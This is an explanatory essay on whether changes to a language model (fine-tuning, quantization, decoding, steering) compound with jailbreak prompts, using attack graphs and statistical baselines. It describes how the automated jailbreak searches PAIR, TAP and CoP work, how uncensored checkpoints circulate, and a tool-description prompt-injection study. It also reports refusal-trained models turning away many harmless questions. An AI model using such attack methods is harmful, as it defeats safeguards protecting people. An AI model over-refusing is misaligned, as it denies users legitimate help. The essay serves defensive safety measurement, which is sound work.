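# How small changes to a language model combine with jailbreak prompts

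## Refusal training, jailbreak prompts and changes made to a model before use

Companies that release large language models for general use train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Most research on jailbreak prompts studies models as their developers released them, but many models reach users through third parties, any of whom may have changed how readily the model refuses. A user can therefore give a jailbreak prompt to a model that has already been slightly altered. It is not yet known whether the effects of the alteration and the prompt simply add up, or whether together they do more damage than their separate effects would suggest.

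### One model, from developer to user

In one hypothetical case, an insurance company wants an assistant for its customers. A developer trains a model, teaches it to refuse harmful requests, tests it and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. A software firm then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case old conversations about claims. Someone else quantizes the result, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The insurer's programmers choose the decoding settings, the rules for picking each next token from the probabilities the model computes. They also apply activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, perhaps to keep the tone polite. The assistant then goes online, and strangers begin sending it prompts.

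Nobody in this chain did anything unusual. Each of the four alterations is a model change. The configuration is the exact combination of weights, precision, decoding settings, steering and any filters around the model that the stranger encounters. The developer tested the safety of the weights it published, but nobody tested the configuration. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that evaluation before release applies to one specific artifact, and that no mechanism ensures anyone evaluates its derivatives before people use them.

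*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, descend from one another. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so nearly the whole family descends from two modified copies rather than directly from IBM's release. Across the models studied, a parent's model card, the page describing what a model is and how it behaves, was on average about twice as long as its child's.

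*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It found that organisations which quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models had become much more popular, and that the use of quantization had risen fivefold.

### How developers train refusal

A pretrained model, or base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The simplest way to teach it to refuse is supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains it on a mix of ordinary prompts with good answers and harmful prompts with written refusals, which raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the target answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that making refusal examples about 5% of the training data is often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of harmful prompts. Since so few examples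 can teach a model to refuse, later training might also disturb that behavior.

Large developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for two generations of models. OpenAI trained o3 to apply a refusal boundary, deciding from the request whether to comply fully or decline. For GPT-5, it judged the answer instead, using the reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is.

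Yuan and colleagues illustrate the reason for the switch with two requests to o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one whose wording hinted at bad intent, although the information was equally dangerous both times. Jailbreak prompts exploit this difference between what a request asks for and how it looks.

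How much protection does refusal training buy? Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from base models and trained each in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that include written reasoning about safety, and preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then tried harmful prompts from two collections. One was a set of 420 drawn from StrongREJECT, some plain and some disguised by well-known tricks, and the other was 2,000 adversarial prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak. They also checked how often each model turned away harmless questions that merely sound alarming. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the results were:

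| Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimization | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |

Judged by the first column, the model in the third row has learned to refuse, but the second column shows barely any improvement over no training. These were small academic training runs, and a commercial developer would spend far more effort. Still, a claim that a model refuses harmful requests is always about a particular set of requests, and a refusal rate near 100% on one set doesn't establish the rate on another. Simply pushing the training harder has a drawback, since the last column shows that every version also began to refuse many questions it should have answered.

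### Black-box access and automated search

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model the attacker can see. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "white-box" for an attacker with some view of the model's internals (its parameters, its activations, or the gradients that show how each input token affects the output). A "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The stranger typing to the insurer's assistant is a black-box attacker, who cannot calculate which rewording would work best and has to try one, read the reply and try another.

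That process is easy to automate, and three systems that do so appear repeatedly in experiments on changed models. Each uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request based on the target model's replies.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model replies, a judge scores the exchange, and the attacker uses the whole history to revise its prompt. The experiments ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries, though successful attacks often took fewer than 20.

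*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a branching search called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several variations, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and only the prompts that score best against the target go through to the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method.

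Composition-of-Principles (*CoP*; Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) gives the attacker model a list of human-written rewriting principles and lets it choose and combine several at once. The judge scores the target's reply and checks that the rewritten prompt keeps the original request. If the wording has drifted too far, the search starts again.

The success rates in these papers are out of date because the targets were models from 2023 and 2024. They also varied widely between models. Chao and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of their test behaviours, Llama 2 on 4% and Claude 2 on none. The procedures are still more useful than the figures because they don't require any information about changes to the target's weights. An experimenter can therefore run the same search on a model before and after a change and compare the results.

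### Attack success rate and the common test sets

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the model's answer as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. A sensible comparison also includes direct requests, which are the same harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, to show what the jailbreak technique added.

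Two papers that report an attack success rate (ASR) may have measured different things. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR as the fraction of test prompts that succeed, with one deterministic answer to each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes another common version, which counts a request as broken if any of up to *K* answers succeeds. If each independent attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time, with no change in the model or the prompt. The choice of judge matters as much. The same translation-based attack scored 96.0% when judged with a keyword list and 2.7% when judged by a language model using a stricter standard.

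The success rate of direct requests, made without a jailbreak prompt, also varies between studies. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent 160 direct requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and counted 31% as successful. In the 2026 benchmarking study, the same model gave no harmful answers to 50 direct requests, according to each of three judges. The questions probably account for much of the difference, since Chu and colleagues covered 16 categories of forbidden content taken from companies' usage policies, and models refuse requests in some of those categories more often than in others.

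Three test sets supply most of the requests:

- AdvBench is the oldest. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it with 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings of text. Later users count 520 instructions, 24 of which ask about making bombs, and many studies use a subset of 50 with the near-duplicates taken out.
- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only and 110 involving an image. Its makers reserve 410 for final testing and forbid tuning on them.
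- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 prompts in six categories. Its scoring rule gives zero to a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is, so a model that agrees to help and then talks nonsense earns little or nothing.

The number of test requests matters when the effect is small. On a 50-request subset, each request accounts for two percentage points, so a model change that weakens refusal by one or two points could easily go undetected.

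### Who makes the change

Someone may weaken a model's refusals by accident, an attacker may weaken them on purpose, or an attacker may find a model that others have already weakened.

Fine-tuning can accidentally make a model more harmful even when the training data is harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports experiments in fine-tuning a model on harmless questions with helpful answers. One version of the data barely changed the model's harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. Rewritten versions that the original model was more inclined to refuse made it more harmful on unrelated requests, though a firm preparing such data would see nothing wrong with them.

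Public fine-tunes show the same unevenness. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the instruct model itself on a safety score averaged over five test suites. The relatives scored 4.9 percentage points lower on average, or about 3.1 points lower if Meta's own base model, which never had the instruction training, is excluded. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. A version whose maker had deliberately removed refusal lost only 1.9 points, less than the 3.1 lost by an ordinary coding fine-tune. These results suggest that the maker's intention is a poor guide to how much safety a derivative has lost, though the models are very small and the sample leans towards well-documented ones.

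An attacker who wants to change the model personally needs more than chat access, such as a copy of the weights or the use of a provider's fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the provider of such a service can detect the abuse and cut off the account, but nobody can do either once the weights are public. Jailbreak prompts matter less to an attacker with the weights, who can cheaply remove most of the refusal training and then make harmful requests directly. Combining a small change with a jailbreak prompt matters more when a provider screens fine-tuning jobs and lets only slight changes through.

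Finding a weakened model takes the least skill of all. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a supply chain in which some people strip the safeguards from open models and others quantize the results and copy them across accounts and sites, so that copies survive when a host deletes the original. An audit cited in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) found more than 8,600 such checkpoints, over half of them packaged for consumer hardware. An application that runs on an accidentally weakened model offers a milder form of the same opportunity, and a black-box attacker can discover it by noticing that prompts that fail elsewhere work there. A company that picked one of the seven fine-tunes Han and Takahashi tested by chance could expect a loss of about three points, but an attacker looking for a weak model would choose the one that lost 14.

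## How computer security models chains of small weaknesses

Security engineers have long dealt with exploit chains, attacks that use several software flaws in a row, each giving the attacker something the next step needs. A step's precondition is a state of the system that makes the step possible or more likely to succeed. If fine-tuning or quantizing a model makes it easier to jailbreak, the alteration is a precondition in the same sense, and the tools for analysing exploit chains may apply to it.

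### Flaws that are worse together

In August 2023 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, announced four flaws in J-Web, the web interface for managing its firewalls and switches. According to the iTnews article *Juniper web management interface open to RCE*, each flaw rated 5.3 (medium) on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the four chained together rated 9.8 (critical).

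CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2023-059* (2023) explains how the flaws combine. One let anyone upload a file without logging in, but only to a restricted directory where the file did nothing. Another let an outsider change the server's settings. An attacker who used both could make the server load the uploaded file and run a program of the attacker's choice on the device. By mid-September, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability Affecting Juniper Devices* (2023) was relaying reports that attackers were using the chain.

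On September 18 a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck got the same result with the settings flaw alone. CERT-EU then noted that this flaw might deserve a high or critical rating by itself. The case is therefore a weaker example of chaining than it first seemed, because one of the four small weaknesses was a large one that had been rated too low. The same mistake is possible with language models. If a jailbreak prompt works on a fine-tuned model, it might have worked just as well on the original, and only testing each part alone would show this.

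Two flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 are a clearer example of one weakness meeting another's precondition. They affected Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile, which companies use to manage employees' phones. According to Rapid7's *Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile exploit chain exploited in the wild* (2025), one flaw (rated 5.3) let an outsider bypass the login, and the other (rated 7.2) let a logged-in user run code on the server. Together they let an outsider run code there. Experts disagree about how many weaknesses there were. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-018* (2025) mentions that the research firm watchTowr doubted whether the two needed separate entries.

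CVSS rates flaws one at a time and has no formal score for chains. In its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST, which maintains CVSS, advises analysts to list the separate flaws with their scores, then score the chain by combining the least restrictive ratings of how hard the flaws are to exploit with the most severe ratings of the damage. In FIRST's example, flaw A does serious damage but requires an account on the machine, and flaw B does little damage but lets a remote attacker run code there. The score for the chain from B to A combines B's ease of access with A's damage.

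This works for Ivanti, but it can't account for Juniper's 9.8. A flaw that any outsider can easily exploit over the network would score well above 5.3 if it did severe damage by itself, so none of the four was severe alone, and the severity came from combining them. Similarly, someone who has only separate safety scores for a fine-tune and a jailbreak prompt can't work out from them how safe the pair is.

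### Attack trees and attack graphs

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) represents such combinations as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the subgoals that lead to it below. The attacker needs only one of the subgoals under an OR node, but all of those under an AND node. In Schneier's example, a burglar could open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the metal, learning the combination or sabotaging the installation. Eavesdropping, one way to learn the combination, is an AND node because the burglar has to listen and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

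The analyst gives each item at the bottom of the tree a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person more, so that the bribe had to be $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because threats would become the cheapest option.

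Schneier applied the same reasoning to PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about the length of their keys. Recording someone's keystrokes is so much easier than breaking the encryption that a longer key hardly matters. Training a model further to refuse direct requests might likewise help little if attackers are sending jailbreak prompts to a weakened copy of the model.

Trees are awkward for modeling an attacker who moves around a network and returns to one machine with privileges gained on another. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) uses a graph instead. Each node is a stage of the attack, such as which machines the attacker has reached and with what privileges, and each edge is an action that leads from one stage to the next. An edge can also be the action of someone who unknowingly helps the attacker, such as an employee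 who runs a program the attacker planted. In the opening section's example, the software firm that fine-tuned the insurer's model would be such a helper.

Oleg Sheyner, Jeannette Wing and colleagues automated the construction of attack graphs, in work reprinted in Longstaff and Wing (2004), *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Each attack step has preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A program called a model checker then finds every sequence of steps that ends in a state the defender wants to prevent.

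*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) replaced sequences of states with rules. Under one rule, roughly, an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a vulnerable program that accepts network connections and the attacker can reach that program. A rule's conditions form an AND join, and two rules with the same conclusion form an OR join. The system also has rules for ordinary file sharing, which is not a flaw, because system administrators told Ou and colleagues that it had contributed to many intrusions. In one example, the attacker takes over a web server, uses it to break into a file server, replaces a program that other machines share, and gains control of a workstation when somebody runs that program.

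### Cut sets

Once the graph exists, the defender can look for a cut set, a group of steps whose removal breaks every path to the attacker's goal. A cut set is minimal if restoring any one of its steps would reopen a path.

The network that Sheyner's group used as an example has two servers behind a firewall, and the intruder wants full control of the second, which holds a database. Four steps are available:

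- take over the first server through a flaw in its login service;
- plant a file that makes a server trust another machine;
- use that trust to log in without a password;
- exploit a flaw on the server to go from ordinary user to administrator.

The intruder can still succeed without the login-service flaw, but will set off the intrusion alarm. Removing any one of the other three flaws makes the attack impossible. Each of those three is therefore a minimal cut set by itself, and a defender who can make only one repair should choose one of them.

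*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves that finding the smallest cut set is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to pick the fewest items that include at least one from each of many lists. Here each list is a path the attacker could take. No known method solves the problem quickly for every large graph, but it is easy to find a minimal cut set, which may not be the smallest. A person can find the smallest by hand in a graph with half a dozen nodes.

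### Passing probabilities through the graph

Cut-set analysis treats each step as either possible or impossible. To estimate how likely an attack is, an analyst assigns a probability to each step. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing a path is the product of its steps' probabilities. Phillips and Swiler replaced each probability *p* with −log *p*, which turns the product into a sum. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can then find the attack most likely to succeed.

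In a Bayesian attack graph, where several paths can lead to the same node, each node has a probability that depends on the nodes before it. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) give the two usual rules in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*. At an AND join, the probability is zero unless every precondition holds, in which case it is the product of the steps' success probabilities, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …. At an OR join, each precondition that holds gives the attacker a separate chance, and the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, a formula called noisy-OR.

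They illustrate the method on a network much like the one above, with success probabilities of 0.8 for planting the trust file, 0.9 for logging in with it, 0.1 for the login-service flaw and 0.1 for the final step to administrator. The intruder can attack the second server directly or go through the first. Applying the two rules node by node gives:

| What the intruder has gained | Calculation | Probability |
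|---|---|---|
| Trust on server 1 | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| User access to server 1 | 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) | 0.748 |
| Trust on server 2, by way of server 1 | 0.8 × 0.748 | 0.598 |
| Trust on server 2, directly | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| User access to server 2 | 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)(1 − 0.9 × 0.598) | 0.871 |
| Full control of server 2 | 0.1 × 0.871 | 0.087 |

The intruder is very likely to get into the second server but unlikely to take it over. Repairing the login-service flaw would lower the chance of a takeover only from 8.71% to 8.65%, because there are easier ways in. Halving the chance that the last step succeeds would halve the chance of a takeover.

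The calculation takes the attacker's skill as given, but attackers also choose their route. Sheyner's group computed the chance that an intruder who always takes the best available option will succeed without setting off an alarm. Using detection probabilities that they admit were arbitrary, they got 20%. Adding a detector on the second server lowered the chance to 16%. Monitoring the link between the two servers lowered it to 2.5%. It would have fallen further if the intruder could not have switched to the direct route, which had been the worse choice until then.

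Most of the probabilities in this literature are guesses. Muñoz-González and colleagues took theirs from earlier work that converted CVSS scores into probabilities, and they acknowledge that those scores measure how serious a flaw is, not how likely an attempt is to work. Researchers studying language models have an advantage here because an attack success rate is a measured frequency, although it depends on how they ran the test.

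### A graph for the insurer's assistant

The attacker is the stranger typing to the insurer's assistant, and the goal is a harmful answer on the screen. An AND join just before the goal requires both that the model writes a harmful answer and that the output filter, a separate check on the model's text, lets it through.

The stranger controls only the input, which may be a direct request or a jailbreak prompt. Whether the model writes a harmful answer depends on that input and on the four changes to the model: fine-tuning, quantization, decoding settings and steering.

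The cut sets depend on which routes to a harmful answer are open. Each row in the table below adds one route to those above it. "A filter miss" means that the filter lets a harmful answer through.

| Route added | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak prompt, if at least one model change is present | (1) a filter miss; (2) the jailbreak prompt; (3) all four model changes together |
| A jailbreak prompt on the unchanged model | (1) a filter miss; (2) the jailbreak prompt |
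| A direct request, if at least one model change is present | (1) a filter miss; (2) the jailbreak prompt and all four changes together |
| A direct request on the unchanged model | (1) a filter miss |

In the first row, the model changes matter a great deal because undoing all four would stop the attack, but this row is also the least realistic. Jailbreak prompts sometimes work on models exactly as their developers released them. The second row describes this case, in which the attack doesn't need the model changes at all. Even the last row applies to some categories of request, as Chu and colleagues showed by sending direct requests to Llama 2.

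The insurer should worry about fine-tuning, although the second row, read literally, implies otherwise. The row is misleading because it allows only the values possible and impossible. Suppose a jailbreak prompt succeeds 10% of the time against the published weights and 40% of the time against the altered model, and the filter misses 5% of harmful answers in both cases. The harmful answer then gets through 0.5% of the time before the changes and 2% after them, so the risk is four times as high even though the cut sets are identical.

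So the graph needs probabilities, but the noisy-OR rule is a poor way to supply them. Suppose that direct requests succeed 5% of the time against the altered model, and that the jailbreak prompt succeeds 10% of the time against the unaltered model. The rule treats the alteration and the prompt as independent chances of success, which gives a combined success rate of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. It can't account for an alteration that makes the prompt more effective, which is what would raise the rate to 40%.

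A Bayesian network can also hold a separate probability for every combination of preconditions instead of using noisy-OR. With four changes that are each present or absent and two types of input, there are 32 probabilities, all of which an experimenter could measure.

The filter is the only item that forms a cut set by itself in every row, because every route passes through it. This is true regardless of how well the filter works. A perfect filter would be a complete defence. Without a filter, the last row would have no cut set. The graph covers only black-box attackers, and someone who downloads the altered weights can run them without the filter.

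### Where the comparison with software fails

Ou and colleagues assume monotonicity, which means that gaining a privilege, such as a login on another machine, never makes later attack steps harder. The assumption is reasonable for networks and greatly reduces computation, because once the program has found that an attacker can do something, it never has to recheck. MulVAL analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds. The tool from Sheyner's group, which tracks sequences of states, took two hours to produce a graph for a network with only four target machines, although most of that time was spent on an inefficient step that the group was still improving.

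Model changes aren't monotone, because some of them make a model safer. At least one of the Llama relatives that Han and Takahashi tested was safer than the instruct model, and compression sometimes lowers attack success. Quantizing a fine-tuned model may therefore make it safer, which a monotone graph can't represent.

The insurer doesn't need to assume monotonicity. That assumption matters when a network has thousands of machines and the number of possible states grows exponentially. Four changes that are each on or off give only 16 configurations, few enough to list them all and give each its own success rate. Accounting for the order of the changes makes the list a little longer, since quantizing a fine-tuned model and fine-tuning a quantized one may give different results.

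Software flaws are also discrete, unlike model changes. A Juniper firewall either runs a repaired version of its software or it doesn't, but fine-tuning can run for more or fewer steps, quantization can keep more or fewer bits, and a steering vector can have any strength. An analyst could set a threshold, for example by counting a change as a weakness only if it raises the model's attack success rate on some test set by at least five percentage points. Four successive changes that each added four points would then all count as harmless, even though together they added sixteen, and the analyst would miss the kind of combination that an attack graph is supposed to find.

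The assumption of independence causes more trouble. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that exploiting a flaw in one place doesn't change the chance of exploiting a similar flaw elsewhere, and that attackers don't improve their chances during the attack. The first assumption may not hold for language models, because a fine-tune and a jailbreak prompt might both weaken the same internal mechanism. Their separate success rates would then be a poor guide to their combined effect. Automated jailbreak searches such as PAIR break the second assumption by design.

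The same problem arises when an output filter checks the model's answers. If the model complies 20% of the time and the filter misses 10% of harmful answers, multiplying the two gives a 2% chance that an attack succeeds. That is correct only if the filter catches every kind of harmful answer equally well, but a disguise that gets a request past the model may also help the answer get past the filter.

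Phillips and Swiler described a version of this problem in 1998. Some attacks require access to two user accounts, and an attacker who can get into one can usually get into the other, so multiplying the two probabilities underestimates the chance of getting into both. They suggested treating access to both accounts as a single event with its own probability. The insurer can do the same. It would run a complete automated search against the altered model and record how often the model writes a harmful answer, which gives one probability for the prompt and all four changes together. It would then measure how often the filter misses those answers, rather than use the filter's miss rate on a standard test. The product of the two numbers is the search's overall success rate, and calculating it this way doesn't assume independence.

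## How to measure whether two weaknesses compound

A complete automated search gives the insurer one success rate for the altered model. That rate measures the risk, but not whether the model changes and the jailbreak prompt made each other worse. To find out, the insurer has to measure the success rate with each weakness alone and decide what rate to expect from the two together if they did not compound.

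### Four measurements

When a jailbreak prompt works on a fine-tuned model, one weakness may be doing all the damage, as with the Juniper flaws. The fine-tuning may have made no difference, or the fine-tuned model may comply just as often with direct requests. Separating these cases from real compounding takes four attack success rates:

| | Direct requests | Jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | *o* | *b* |
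| Changed model | *a* | *j* |

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether adding example conversations to a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) makes a model safer. They defined the "interaction effect" as the safety rate with both the system prompt and the examples, minus the rate with the system prompt alone. But they never tested the examples without a system prompt, so that difference could be the effect of the examples alone.

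Their comparison of two system prompts does use four measurements, and it shows that the effect of adding harmless examples depended on the prompt. Under jailbreak attack, the examples lowered the safety of Qwen-7B-Chat from 96.5% to 75.3% when the system prompt described a task, but raised it slightly, from 94.6% to 95.2%, when the prompt described a role.

All four tests also need the same requests, the same judge and the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical analogy. A new treatment isn't shown to be better if more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Researchers make similar mistakes when they compare jailbreaks. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked the open model Vicuna-7B, rewriting the request beat wrapping it in a fictional story by 32 percentage points. After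 they changed how many answers each attack could collect and how many searches the rewriting attack could run, the fictional story beat rewriting by 50 percentage points.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline assumes that the change adds as many percentage points under attack as it does for direct requests, so the predicted joint rate is *a* + *b* − *o*. The formula subtracts *o* because *a* and *b* both include the requests that the original model would have answered anyway.

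Another baseline, the noisy-OR rule from attack graphs, treats the two weaknesses as independent routes to a harmful answer and predicts a success rate of 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). It counts the original model's failures twice, which an analyst can correct by dividing (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) by (1 − *o*). When success rates are low, it gives almost the same prediction as adding points.

The last baseline adds log-odds. If the success rate is *p*, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 1% and 99% have log-odds of about −4.6 and +4.6. The baseline assumes that the change shifts the log-odds by the same amount with and without the attack, so the change multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases. The predicted joint odds are then the odds of *a* times the odds of *b*, divided by the odds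 of *o*.

These baselines differ most near 0% and 100%. Depending on the starting rate, the same shift of 1.0 in log-odds raises an attack's success rate from 1% to 2.7%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. An experimenter who tests a fine-tuned model against an attack that already succeeds 95% of the time might therefore see a gain of only three points and conclude that the fine-tuning was harmless.

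No choice of scale helps when an attack's success rate is already 100%. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one persuasion-based attack succeeded on all 50 requests against Vicuna-7B, according to their rubric-based judge, so a change that weakened the model further would have no visible effect. A rate of 0% is also a problem because its log-odds are minus infinity, and a model that refuses all 50 direct requests might still comply about 6% of the time on a larger sample. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing requests and attacks that keep the four rates well away from 0% and 100%, for example by giving the attack fewer attempts.

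### One result on three scales

Wang and colleagues also ran two models with their reasoning mode on and off, a setting that an operator can change. They sent 520 direct requests from AdvBench, then repeated each one with each of six well-known jailbreak techniques, for 3,120 attacks. Switching on reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 1.7 percentage points less safe on direct requests (from 99.0% to 97.3%) and 23.6 points less safe under attack (from 75.6% to 52.0%).

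The table gives their results as attack success rates, with the predictions of the three baselines. The other model is Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B.

| | Qwen3-8B | Pangu-Embedded-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, reasoning off | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Direct request, reasoning on | 2.7% | 25.0% |
| Jailbreak, reasoning off | 24.4% | 15.7% |
| Predicted jailbreak, reasoning on: adding points | 26.1% | 40.5% |
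| Predicted: independent routes (corrected) | 25.7% | 36.6% |
| Predicted: adding log-odds | 47.0% | 96.9% |
| **Measured jailbreak, reasoning on** | **48.0%** | **57.9%** |

Qwen3-8B's two weaknesses appear to compound severely in percentage points, but they add up in log-odds. The measured rate is 22 points higher than either of the first two baselines predicts, while reasoning mode shifted the log-odds by 1.01 for direct requests and 1.05 for jailbreaks. Pangu also shows compounding in percentage points, but its joint rate is far below what adding log-odds predicts. The 0.2% is very uncertain, but even if the true figure were 1%, reasoning mode would have shifted direct requests by 3.5 and jailbreaks by only 2.0.

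The close match for Qwen3-8B may be luck, because its direct-request rates come from only about 5 harmful answers out of 520 with reasoning off and 14 with it on. Given ordinary sampling error in those counts, adding log-odds could have predicted anything from about 25% to 72%. The jailbreak rates are also averages over techniques of very different strength, so equal shifts in the averages needn't mean equal shifts for each technique. With reasoning off, for example, Pangu gave safe answers to 98.5% of requests disguised as poems but only 63.1% of those that used the most effective technique. The large excess in percentage points is much more reliable, because it depends mainly on the thousands of jailbreak attempts.

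### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding whether to deploy a change, because they convert directly into numbers of harmful answers. Suppose the insurer expects 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of them with a jailbreak prompt. Based on the Qwen3-8B figures, switching on reasoning would produce about 15 more harmful answers from the 900 direct requests and about 24 more from the 100 jailbreaks. A safety test that used only direct requests would miss most of these additional harmful answers.

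Comparing the measured rate with the independent-routes baseline shows whether an attack graph can use the noisy-OR rule for a particular change and prompt. For both models here, the measured rate was much higher than the baseline, so the graph would need a measured probability for the combination.

Log-odds are better suited to questions about mechanism. A constant shift in log-odds would suggest that the change moves the model towards compliance by the same amount whatever the prompt, and an experimenter could then predict how the changed model would respond to other attacks. Such predictions can be unreliable, as the one for Pangu missed by 39 points.

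Whether two weaknesses compound depends on the baseline, unless an effect changes direction. If a change to the model makes one attack more successful and another less successful, no rescaling can make the two effects equal.

### A formal test

The best example of a formal test comes from a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by placing identical malicious text in either the output or the description of a software tool. Gemini-3-Flash followed the instructions 8.8% of the time when they were in the output and 74.6% when they were in the description, while GPT-4.1 followed them 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description.

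Two logistic regressions, fitted to the results of 6,830 attempts, tested whether the effect of placement differed between models. Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of success by adding up terms. The simpler version had terms for the model, the type of task, the attacker's goal and the placement, so it could only fit a shift in log-odds from moving the text that was the same for every model. The fuller version let the shift vary by model, which takes 12 extra parameters for 13 models.

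The fuller version will always fit at least slightly better, so we need to test whether the improvement is more than chance would produce. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the log-probabilities that the two versions assign to the actual results. If placement affected all models equally, the statistic would average about 12, the number of extra parameters (its "degrees of freedom"), and would exceed 21 only one time in twenty. Sakib and colleagues got 1036.4, far above that threshold.

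The paper's appendix gives a statistic of 1351.5 with 26 degrees of freedom for what appears to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference. The correct number of degrees of freedom for 13 models and two placements is 12, and either result is far beyond chance. However, the statistic doesn't measure how large the effect is, because it also grows with the number of attempts.

The same test works for a model change and a jailbreak prompt. Let *C* be 1 for the changed model and 0 for the original, and let *A* be 1 for the jailbreak prompt and 0 for a direct request. The regression is

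log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*A* + β₃*CA*

and β₃ measures compounding in log-odds, with one degree of freedom. For Qwen3-8B, β₃ is about 0.04, with a margin of error of about 1.0 either way. That is too wide to rule out compounding, since a β₃ of 1.0 would mean that the change multiplied the odds of success by 2.7 times as much under attack as it did for direct requests. Compounding in percentage points needs a separate calculation, (*j* − *b*) − (*a* − *o*), which comes to 21.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

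### Small samples and unstable results

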